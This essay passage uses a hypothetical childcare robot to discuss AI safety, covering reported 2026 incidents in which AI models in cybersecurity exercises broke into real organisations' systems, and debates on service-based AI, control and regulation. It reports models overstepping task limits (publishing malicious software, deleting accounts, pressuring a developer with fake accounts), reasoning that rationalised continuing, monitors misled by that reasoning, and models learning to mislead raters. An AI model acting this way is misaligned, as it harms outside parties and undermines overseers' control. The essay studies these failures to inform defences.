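The robot's behaviour is a more immediate concern. If it trains on twenty exchanges each afternoon, it will see 5,000 examples over 250 afternoons, close to the 6,000 in the experiments at OpenAI. If the parents tend to give better ratings to reports that leave out bumps and tantrums, a quarter of the examples could easily teach the robot to mislead them. A quarter was enough to cause broad misalignment when the examples were subtly wrong health advice. A well-meaning family's data would probably be milder, and Wang and colleagues found that data written by people, unlike deliberately wrong answers from a model, caused broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly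 misaligned or became somewhat incoherent during training. The experiment with cheating on programming tasks is more worrying here, because it suggests that a robot rewarded for hiding one kind of thing may become more deceptive in general and still pass a test for malice.

A manufacturer could send every robot a small set of good examples each week, since 120 were enough to repair a model that had learned to write insecure code. It could also have each robot report the activity of features such as the toxic persona, which would reveal less about the family than video would. But after a few months of learning at home, a million robots would be a million slightly different models, so the manufacturer could no longer test just one. Asking each robot the 44 questions would produce 44 million answers, which another model could grade without much trouble. Finding problems that those questions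 miss takes a broad audit like the one Kutasov and colleagues used, and the manufacturer would have to repeat it for each robot as it changed.

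## When a limited assignment had effects outside its limits

A manufacturer that can't remove a general model's other abilities can still try to keep the model within its job. In 2026 several AI companies discovered that models given small, self-contained jobs had been acting far outside them. The jobs were security exercises, which have little in common with childcare, but the companies had recorded every step and could examine how the limits failed.

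### Four exercises at Anthropic

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can break into computers, to choose suitable safeguards. In one common test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester invents a company, hides a piece of secret text (the "flag") on one of the company's machines, and tells the model to get in and find it. The task is limited to one target and one answer, with a cap on time or computing.

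On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. In September Anthropic reported a fourth case and analysed the models' behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had built all four exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, because the aim was to measure what they could do.

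In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had the task of breaking into a fictional company. It reached the real internet and decided to publish harmful software in a public repository used by programmers everywhere. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated. Publishing took more than a thousand steps, during which the model tried and failed to get money for something it needed. Fifteen outside computers, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages, installed the software. One of these computers leaked login details, which the model used to enter that firm's live database. The repository removed the software within an hour.

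Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it came across a real company with almost the same name. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, and in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it acknowledged that the users were real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

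The third model was for internal research, and its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet, tested whether it was real, and wrongly decided that it was a sealed copy of the whole internet. The model then entered one company's system, downloaded files and left a program for controlling the machine remotely. Later it recognised the company's name and stopped without anyone telling it to.

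An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times during the session, but the command for ending the exercise didn't work because of another setup mistake. Meanwhile, it entered an outside organisation's system, changed some settings and read one person's private information. It stopped only when its computing budget ran out.

In July Anthropic thought the first three cases were closer to a failure of setup than of the models. In September it withdrew that judgement and named two faults in the models. One was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its exercise or tried to hide what it did.

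There is fairly strong evidence that the model's reasoning was biased. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the original had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the responses probably came from real systems, whereas the original's reasoning had clearly treated them as real in only about 1% of its steps. The model could recognise the signs, but mostly failed to do so during the task.

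### Cases at other companies

Irregular's exercises caused problems for other companies too. CTV News reported in August that a mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model unintended internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much as other companies' models had. OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models had entered a real website whose name matched the fictional target in an Irregular exercise.

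Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, but the public learned of it only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked Google about it. In TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had stopped in all three cases. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google considered the model's behaviour appropriate and saw no need to disclose the incidents because it had done no damage. Outside observers disagreed, because the model had still broken in.

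### What keeps a system inside its task

A task's boundary can depend on the system's surroundings, such as a disconnected cable or a locked door. It can also depend on what the system believes about those surroundings, because a system willing to respect a limit must still recognise when it has reached one. Finally, it can depend on the system's willingness to stop when it reaches the limit or can't finish the job.

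In all four exercises, the surroundings failed first because the connection was open, so the other two safeguards had to keep the models in bounds. Anthropic tested how well they did this by replaying altered parts of the records and checking whether the models still acted outside the exercise.

| Model | Change to the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before |
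| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never used its original route, but looked for a simulated one 22% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Went on to the real site 67% of the time, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | Went on 23% of the time, mostly just to read |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the tester not to go there | Never went on |
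| Research model | Permission to quit a broken exercise without penalty | Always quit within four turns of losing its target |

As Mythos 5 settled on its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its actions hardly changed, so correcting the belief was not enough unless the correction left no room for doubt. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, and its mistake was about permission. The research model's replay suggests that an easy way out can make a model much more likely to stop. Without one, when Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had originally recognised the company and backed off, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

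### The same three limits in the house

Suppose a manufacturer tells its childcare robot, "You cannot open the front door." This was true in the test house, but one family has an electronic lock that accepts commands from any device on the home network. If the robot discovers that it can open the door and still trusts the manufacturer's statement, it may conclude that the street outside is part of a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the surroundings. The instruction "Do not open the front door" would still make sense after the robot discovered that it could open the door.

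A mistaken belief could be more dangerous in an emergency. Suppose the manufacturer holds a choking drill in each home on one afternoon in twenty, while a real case occurs on one in 100,000. When the watching service reports that Sam is choking, a drill is 5,000 times more likely than a real case. A robot that relies on those frequencies will need very strong evidence to conclude that Sam is really choking. Without it, the robot might tap him gently on the back or not call an ambulance.

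Training could make this worse. Anthropic says many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming they are in one when unsure. A childcare robot would probably have practised in thousands of simulated homes. The manufacturer could reduce the danger by having the phone system redirect emergency calls to a practice number during drills. The right response would then be the same in a drill as in a real emergency, and the robot would have no reason to work out whether Sam was really choking.

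A second model that checks the first may not catch the mistake. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning and actions after the fact, on the Mythos 5 record. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. In the services design, the checking service would face the same problem if it read the planner's explanation that this was only a drill. It would do better to look at the video of Sam before reading the explanation.

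A reminder can also become less effective as the model takes more steps. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 record that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when three of its own steps came in between. Parents usually give their instructions once, before they leave. If they tell the robot at noon never to hold Sam down to make him sleep, it may have taken hundreds of steps by the time he is standing up in his cot and screaming. The manufacturer could easily have the robot's software repeat the important rules before every action.

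Getting toddlers to nap when they won't sleep is a lot like attempting an exercise whose target is gone. The job has become impossible, and a system that values finishing it will start to consider actions nobody intended. The research model could have quit, but a childcare robot can't leave two toddlers alone. It needs someone to hand over to, such as a neighbour who has agreed to come within five minutes, and that arrangement has to work when it is needed, unlike the command that failed for Opus 4.6.

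Customers may not want a robot that gives up readily. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first practised on tasks where the right response was to accept failure. The second was trained to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Parents comparing two robots would probably make the same choice, since a robot that keeps calling the neighbour is a nuisance in everyday use.

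### Faulty setup or misbehaving models

One argument for blaming the setup is that these incidents were rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and six led to an intrusion, or about 1 in 23,500. The review missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and many kinds of non-security test, and found no other case as serious. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, said an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of any agent hacking outsiders.

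The remedies are also ordinary. Testers can cut the connection and check that it is cut, specify what is out of bounds, make sure the exercise has a solution, and watch the model while it works. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar argues that this was a containment problem, which basic security practices from the past three decades can still handle. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most such incidents, but warns that this may not remain true as models improve.

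The low rate offers limited reassurance, because most of the 141,006 runs probably never left a model with an open connection and no way to finish its exercise. When Anthropic replayed the moments just before the intrusions, Mythos 5 went ahead with the intrusion about three-quarters of the time, Opus 4.7 did so more often, and the research model almost always did. The replays overstate how often a model starting fresh would do this, because they began from runs that had already gone wrong. But even if childcare robots went outside their assigned task on only 1 afternoon in 23,500, a million of them would do so in about 43 homes every day.

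Critics also criticized Irregular's account for treating the cases as one incident because they had the same cause. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. Irregular had not said how many cases there were.

Two other cases are hard to explain by setup mistakes alone. In July OpenAI reported that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of a test environment that really was sealed, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In the other case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute's prompt listed the networks the models were allowed to attack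 and named several systems they were not. The institute still found 19 actions outside the exercise, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained action against real people and organisations.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused and that the institute found no resulting harm. The setup also contributed, because the prompt never explained what the models could and couldn't do with the open internet.

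The strongest evidence that the models matter is that they behaved differently when given the same opportunity. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer, and only 12% for Sonnet 5. A faulty setup can't account for those differences. It is less clear that the newer models would behave better outside a test, since they acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have behaved better because they knew they were being tested.

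Both sides are probably partly right. An isolated environment would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, whatever was wrong with the models. Isolation is enough for a security exercise, which doesn't need the outside world. A childcare robot can't be isolated, so its safety depends much more on its beliefs and its willingness to stop.

### A system that cannot leave its task

A translation model can be much more limited. Suppose it runs on a computer with no network connection, takes in a page of Portuguese and returns a page of English. It could still do harm if it got the dose wrong on a medicine label and someone followed it. But if it concluded that the label was part of a simulation, the worst result would be a bad translation, because it would have no way to enter the pharmacy's computer. Its limits don't depend on its beliefs or on its willingness to stop.

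Disconnecting the computer is only part of the protection. Anthropic's models were also supposed to have no network connection, but a mistake gave them one, and they could use it because they were able to run programs and contact other machines. If the translation model can only return text, it could not use a network connection made by accident, even if it were a general model that had kept all its other abilities.

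Some parts of the childcare robot could work this way. The service that chooses lunch could be limited to returning a menu, and the phone could have fixed circuits that reach only the parents, the neighbour and the ambulance service. The robot then couldn't hire a locksmith or contact a stranger, whatever its reasoning. But it could still fake an emergency, because the line to the ambulance service has to stay open.

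## Whether safe services protect against general agents built by others

Even if a million families used the childcare robot for ten years and it proved safer than human babysitters, other people would have been building other machines during that time. One of those machines could be an open-ended agent able to do harm on a very large scale.

A safe childcare robot may make it slightly less likely that others build dangerous general agents. Parents who own a good limited robot have little reason to buy an unlimited one, and engineers who work on childcare robots are not working on open-ended agents. One participant in the online discussion of Drexler's report made the same point about research budgets in general. But the robot may also increase the risk. Its manufacturer will have funded better planning models, which other companies can use for other purposes, and a hostile agent could try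 to take over a million robots with arms, cameras and internet connections. People still depend on defences against dangerous agents, or on rules that stop others from building them.

### Drexler's period of preparation

Drexler accepted that services alone would not prevent dangerous agents, but he argued that services that outperform people could exist before agents of similar ability. During that time, the people who control the services could use them, with no comparable opponent to interfere, to strengthen the world's defences so that it was ready for any agent that appeared later.

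The argument starts from what Bostrom called "superpowers", such as hacking, strategy or persuasion. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability far exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler pointed out that whether an agent has a superpower depends on the world as much as on the agent. A program that finds software flaws better than any human team would be overwhelming if nothing like it existed. It would be much less dangerous if defenders had already spent three years using equally good programs to find and fix flaws in their own software.

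Drexler described how people might prepare, with some teams using AI to design attacks and others using it to design defences. Because the contests are simulated, the organisers could let attackers use technologies that may not even be possible. They could also give defenders far more computing power and material, since a world that prepares early could have more of both than an attacker. Once a defence wins by a wide margin, people build it before they need it. They then need surveillance to establish the most that any untrusted person or machine could physically do, and security services strong enough to stop it.

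None of this requires knowing what a hostile agent wants. If it needs a laboratory to make a virus, for example, the defenders only have to notice and block its access to laboratories. As preparation, each household robot could be made to accept new software only after a person in the house presses a button on it. An agent that broke into the manufacturer's network could not then take over all million robots at once.

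Drexler preferred this to building one benevolent agent to take charge of the world. He thought nobody could define human values in a way most people would accept or build an agent they would trust with such power, and that powerful countries would probably attack the project before it succeeded. He also wanted defences that could not double as weapons, because countries tend to arm themselves when they feel threatened by a neighbour's defences. But surveillance that can track what every untrusted person could do would also be very useful to a government that wanted to control its citizens. Drexler left open who would run such a system and under what law.

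### How long the preparation could last

Wei Dai asked why there would be a period without opposition. Drexler had argued that powerful services *can* come before agents, but the plan needs them to come well before. Once services could do any research task well enough, someone could connect them into an agent or use them to invent one. Anyone who hoped to take over the world would have a strong reason to hurry, because the defences would not be ready yet.

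In simple terms, the plan works only if

time from powerful services to the first dangerous agent > time needed to prepare.

Automated research would probably shorten the time needed to build a general agent more than the time needed to prepare defences. An agent consists mostly of software, so services could do nearly all the work of building one. Services could also design defences quickly, but people would still have to replace old hospital computers, build vaccine factories and pass laws. If that takes five years and someone can build an agent in one, the agent would arrive four years before the defences were finished.

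Shah replied that, as he understood Drexler's view, services could already do anything an agent could do, so there would be little reason to build one, and an agent not much more capable than the surrounding services could not take over the world. Dai answered that in that case ordinary police and armies, equipped with services, would be enough, without special defences against agents. His best guess was that Drexler expected agents to require conceptual breakthroughs that services did not, which would delay agents.

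Shah thought that Drexler had written about defences mainly for readers who, like Shah, expected a unified agent to outperform a collection of services. Shah added one reason of his own to expect a delay, which was that the training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and nobody clearly knew how to use them to make an agent with unlimited goals.

The two replies are hard to combine. The preparation matters much only if agents are much stronger than services, but in that case there is also a large reward for building an agent before the preparation is finished. Drexler's plan therefore depends on agents being hard to build, and events since 2019 have weakened the case that they are. One general model now provides many different services, and developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools and a task. The models in Anthropic's security exercises were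 not open-ended agents, but one of them worked on its task for more than a thousand steps, so long-range planning did not require a breakthrough beyond those needed for services.

### Which services arrive first

Dai also objected that services that increase risk would tend to arrive before services that reduce it. Many services that reduce risk seem to need broad judgement, for example to predict how disruptive a new technology will be, notice what its inventors have overlooked, or recognise that a plan would close off better options later. A service that increases risk can often be a narrow technical problem-solver. He concluded that a world of services would be quite unsafe and hard to make safe, whereas an agent would be highly unsafe by default but research might make it safe. Dai therefore opposed pushing for the services model until people understood the order of arrival better, and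 thought any prediction about the model's safety should be very uncertain.

In the bathroom lock example, a service that opens locks has to know about locks, but someone deciding whether to give it to a million household robots has to think about burglars, violent former partners, confused grandparents and the police.

Hacking fits Dai's argument less well, because a program that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. But the owner must then write a patch, test it and get every customer to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Aguirre's proposal, described below, restricts general AI, but he makes an exception for a case like those that worried Dai. He would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and took no action by itself.

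General models have made Dai's prediction harder to judge, because the same model can write an attack program and discuss whether a technology will be disruptive. But developers can check within seconds whether an attack program works, while it may take ten years to find out whether a forecast about society was good. Training most easily improves what people can check, so Dai's order may still hold for quality, with models becoming good at writing attack programs before they become good at judging how technology will affect society.

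### Why a less likely danger can matter more

Ngo accepted that services might come first but still thought that safety researchers should concentrate on agents. He argued that if agents are ten times as dangerous as services, and the chance that anyone ever builds them is above 10%, agents are the bigger threat. With *p* as that chance, agents matter more when

*p* × danger from agents > danger from services.

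Suppose, for illustration, that a world of services has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe and a world with agents has a 20% chance. If the probability *p* that someone builds agents is 0.1, agents contribute 2 percentage points of risk, the same as services. If *p* is 0.5, agents contribute 10 percentage points, five times as much as services. A perfect safety record for childcare robots would improve the services figure but have little effect on *p*.

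Ngo added that larger risks are usually easier to reduce in absolute terms. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5.

Shah accepted Ngo's arithmetic but not the conclusion Ngo drew from it. At the time, about one person was working on the services model and tens to hundreds on agents, so one more researcher might do more good on services even if agents were the larger danger. Shah also argued that services could make agents easier to deal with later, because people who already had strong services would have a better chance of confining an agent or supervising it with a strong overseer. Given enough time, they could build global systems that controlled new agents much as governments control most people today.

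When Ngo asked how likely this was, Shah suggested perhaps 5% and described the number as completely made up. Ngo thought it would take both very powerful services and very good global coordination, and considered both unlikely. He also expected people to decide that the warnings had been wrong if services came and did no great harm. Ten years of childcare robots without serious harm could have this effect, since parents who trust their robot may see little reason to pay for defences against machines they have never encountered.

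Ngo also expected agents to overtake services, because an agent with long-term goals has its own reason to improve itself, whereas services improve only as fast as cautious people direct them to. Shah conceded this advantage but doubted that it was large.

Ngo's calculation treats the two dangers as separate, which is its weak point. If Dai is right that people can assemble agents out of services, better services also raise *p*. The factor of ten and the 10% were illustrations too, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

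### Defence, and whether one agent could win

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) considers a situation in which some careful people already have powerful AI under control, and then someone careless loses control of theirs. Byrnes doubted that the careful people's AI would protect everyone, partly because attacking can be easier than defending. A runaway system needs only one method that works, such as an engineered disease or an attack on the power supply, while the defenders have to block every method. If there are twenty possible methods and the defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, their chance of stopping all twenty is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

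Defenders also face limits that a runaway system does not. A runaway system can steal money, break into computers and copy itself without permission. The defenders' AI has to obey the law, and its owners have to persuade power companies and governments to let it protect their systems. It could therefore be just as capable as the runaway system and still lose. If this is right, defence alone is not enough, and people would have to prevent most careless projects from producing a runaway system.

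The economist Robin Hanson has long thought this kind of disaster unlikely. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that innovation comes mostly from many small improvements, made by many organisations and spread among them. On this view, an AI could suddenly overwhelm everyone else only with an extraordinarily large advance that its competitors could neither match nor copy. In an economy full of specialised services, a new agent, like a new company, would face many rivals that were almost as good in every field it entered.

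The evidence so far is mixed. No developer is far ahead of the rest. On Moonshot's hacking test, for example, DeepSeek's open model scored close to Moonshot's. But Moonshot's score had more than doubled in a single version, a larger step than Hanson's account would suggest. Many services now run on copies of a few general models, so they are much less independent than companies in an ordinary market. A flaw in one model could affect thousands of services at once.

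Hanson's argument is strongest against the fear that one agent will outcompete the whole world. It does less to rule out attacks that don't require outcompeting everyone. For example, someone could release a dangerous virus without being better than everyone else at making vaccines.

### Aguirre's limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence

If defence is uncertain, governments could try to stop people from building dangerous agents while still allowing limited AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, proposed rules based on three properties in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

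*Strong autonomy* means that a system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight, or that someone could easily make it do so. *Strong generality* means that a system has a wide range of uses, including tasks it was not deliberately trained for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. *Strong intelligence* means that a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks.

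Aguirre's examples show that a system can have some of the three properties, autonomy, generality and expert-level ability, without the others. Self-driving cars and robots are autonomous but not general. GPT-4 was general but neither autonomous nor at expert level. AlphaFold is expert but narrow. Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence as a system with all three properties, and the rules become stricter as a system acquires more of them.

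| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guarantee that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and an off switch that nobody can remove, among other requirements |
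| Any system above the computing limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays within a stated limit.

Under these rules, a childcare robot made of narrow services would be autonomous, and if it were as good as an expert nanny, it would have two of the three properties. The manufacturer would have to register it, submit a safety case and pay for independent audits, which seems reasonable for a machine that looks after toddlers. If the manufacturer instead used a general model at expert level, the same robot would have all three properties. Instructing it to discuss only childcare would not change this, because the definitions cover what the system can do or could easily be made to do. That approach fits the evidence that fine-tuning and instructions leave most of a general model's abilities in place.

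Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm the systems caused, even if no one could prove negligence, as owners of wild animals often are. Everyone responsible for a system would share that liability, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, run on little computing power, or provably controllable. Aguirre hopes that most companies would then choose not to build a fully general agent.

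Liability does little to deter someone who expects to take over the world or to hide. To stop such people, Aguirre relies on computing limits, starting at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ per second for running one. No model had reached the training limit by March 2025. Countries could enforce the limits because only a few companies make the specialised chips. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message quickly. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Chips could also stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their permission.

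The limits would weaken over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for the same image recognition performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, after five years a developer could achieve with 10²⁷ operations what had previously required almost a hundred times as many. An international agency could lower the limits, but would have to keep doing so despite companies' complaints. Aguirre accepts that such limits probably wouldn't prevent a general agent capable of serious harm unless they were set quite low, and relies on them mainly to stop systems far beyond human ability.

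Companies have commercial reasons to merge separate services into one large agent. Aguirre's plan could give them a reason to keep services separate, which Drexler's model lacked. Aguirre, who cites that model as an example of what to build instead, notes that a modular system may take more engineering than one huge network. If the law limits the size of the network, the modular system may become the practical choice. Still, the plan requires China and the United States each to decide against building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and then to agree on how to check each other. The plan would also have been easier to start earlier. Aguirre warned that a kind of system is very hard to withdraw once many people have it, and by his definitions the leading models that now work as agents probably already have all three properties.

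### A guard without goals, and a company's promise

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues propose removing one of Aguirre's three properties from very capable systems. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

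The Scientist AI is intended partly as a guard on agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was above a threshold. For a childcare robot, the threshold would have to be very low. If the robot takes 500 actions in an afternoon, and the guard allows anything with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, the total chance could still be almost 1 in 2,000. Across a million robots, that would allow up to 500 serious harms a day on average. The real figure would probably be far lower, because most actions carry almost no risk. But the guard would have to distinguish between tiny probabilities with few real accidents to learn from.

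Such a guard protects people only from agents whose owners install it. It could help against everyone else's agents if the law required it, or if defenders used the Scientist AI to design vaccines and more secure software. Someone could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal and then takes that action. Aguirre expects this problem to be general, since it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. LawZero would therefore have to keep its own model secure.

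Microsoft promised a different restriction in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a plan for "humanist superintelligence". Suleyman wanted systems that outperform people at particular problems, such as those in medicine, and rejected building an unlimited, highly autonomous system. A medical system like this would resemble one of Drexler's services. But Suleyman also wanted an AI companion for everyone, and people talk to companions about all kinds of subjects, so it is hard to see how Microsoft would confine that product to one. The promise also binds only Microsoft, and only for as long as its managers keep it. The plan may still help test whether customers will pay for limited systems when rivals offer unlimited ones.

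### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until new safety rules exist, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write and enforce those rules. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

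Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early summary, included any system that matched human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. A robot that is only as good as a nanny, a cook and a programmer might have met the first definition but not the second.

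Another part of the bill would cause more trouble for the robot's manufacturer. It bans any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that one is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Reason and Roll Call together describe five of the traits, and the right-hand column applies each one to a childcare robot that runs on a general model.

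| Precursor trait | The robot |
|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | The model may be able to write and test AI programs, although the robot never does |
| Can hack into computers | It keeps most of the model's hacking skill unless the developer removed it |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | This depends largely on what the developer left out of training |
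| Can deceive humans | A robot that could leave a child's fall out of its report might count |
| Can modify its own functions | A robot that adjusts its own parameters every night might count |

The bill would probably treat the robot nanny much like the model it runs on. The manufacturer could argue that a robot that only makes lunch does not "display" an ability to do AI research. That argument looks weak, because the bill describes the traits as capacities, and a tester could bring them out by asking the model to write a program. On a literal reading, the parents would also break the law by possessing the robot. A robot with a narrow model would easily avoid the first three traits, but it might still fail on deception if it could falsely tell Ruth that the biscuits had run out. Much would depend on how the new department interpreted the bill's wording.

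According to the press release, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. In principle, this might make a general-model nanny safe, but removal after training is often easy to reverse, and Moonshot's attempt at removal left most of its model's hacking skill in place.

### The case against the bill

Reason's main objection is that the bill punishes people for what a system might do instead of for harm it has done. Its article also argues that the bill covers AI already in use. The sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, both of which the bill lists as traits. The criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI, only once and does not define it.

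Others object that a ban in one country would move the work elsewhere. RedState's *Sanders' Gift to Beijing* (2026), an openly hostile article, quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who thinks China is unlikely to stop if the United States does. The AI researcher Gary Marcus found some parts of the bill defensible but considered a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI too broad. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and shares the sponsors' fears, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

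The bill's sponsors want to pause advanced AI because of what current models can do, so they may not mind that the bill covers those models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and hoped that AI would produce medical breakthroughs. But the bill's list of traits does not distinguish between a model designing weapons and the same model putting a toddler to bed, so a manufacturer of childcare robots would have good reason to worry.

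A law that only Americans have to obey would stop the American nanny robot but leave a foreign laboratory free to build something far more dangerous. The bill's sponsors answer that it would also direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Aguirre's chip controls would provide a way to enforce an agreement, but only if the countries that make the chips took part.

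According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends at the start of January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

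Casar has since described a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement as an important priority for the next Congress, and thinks it might attract Republican votes. Such a ban would probably still allow the childcare robot to be sold, since the robot does not design AI. But it could stop the manufacturer from using AI to develop the next version, and Drexler's services model depends on automating that kind of work.
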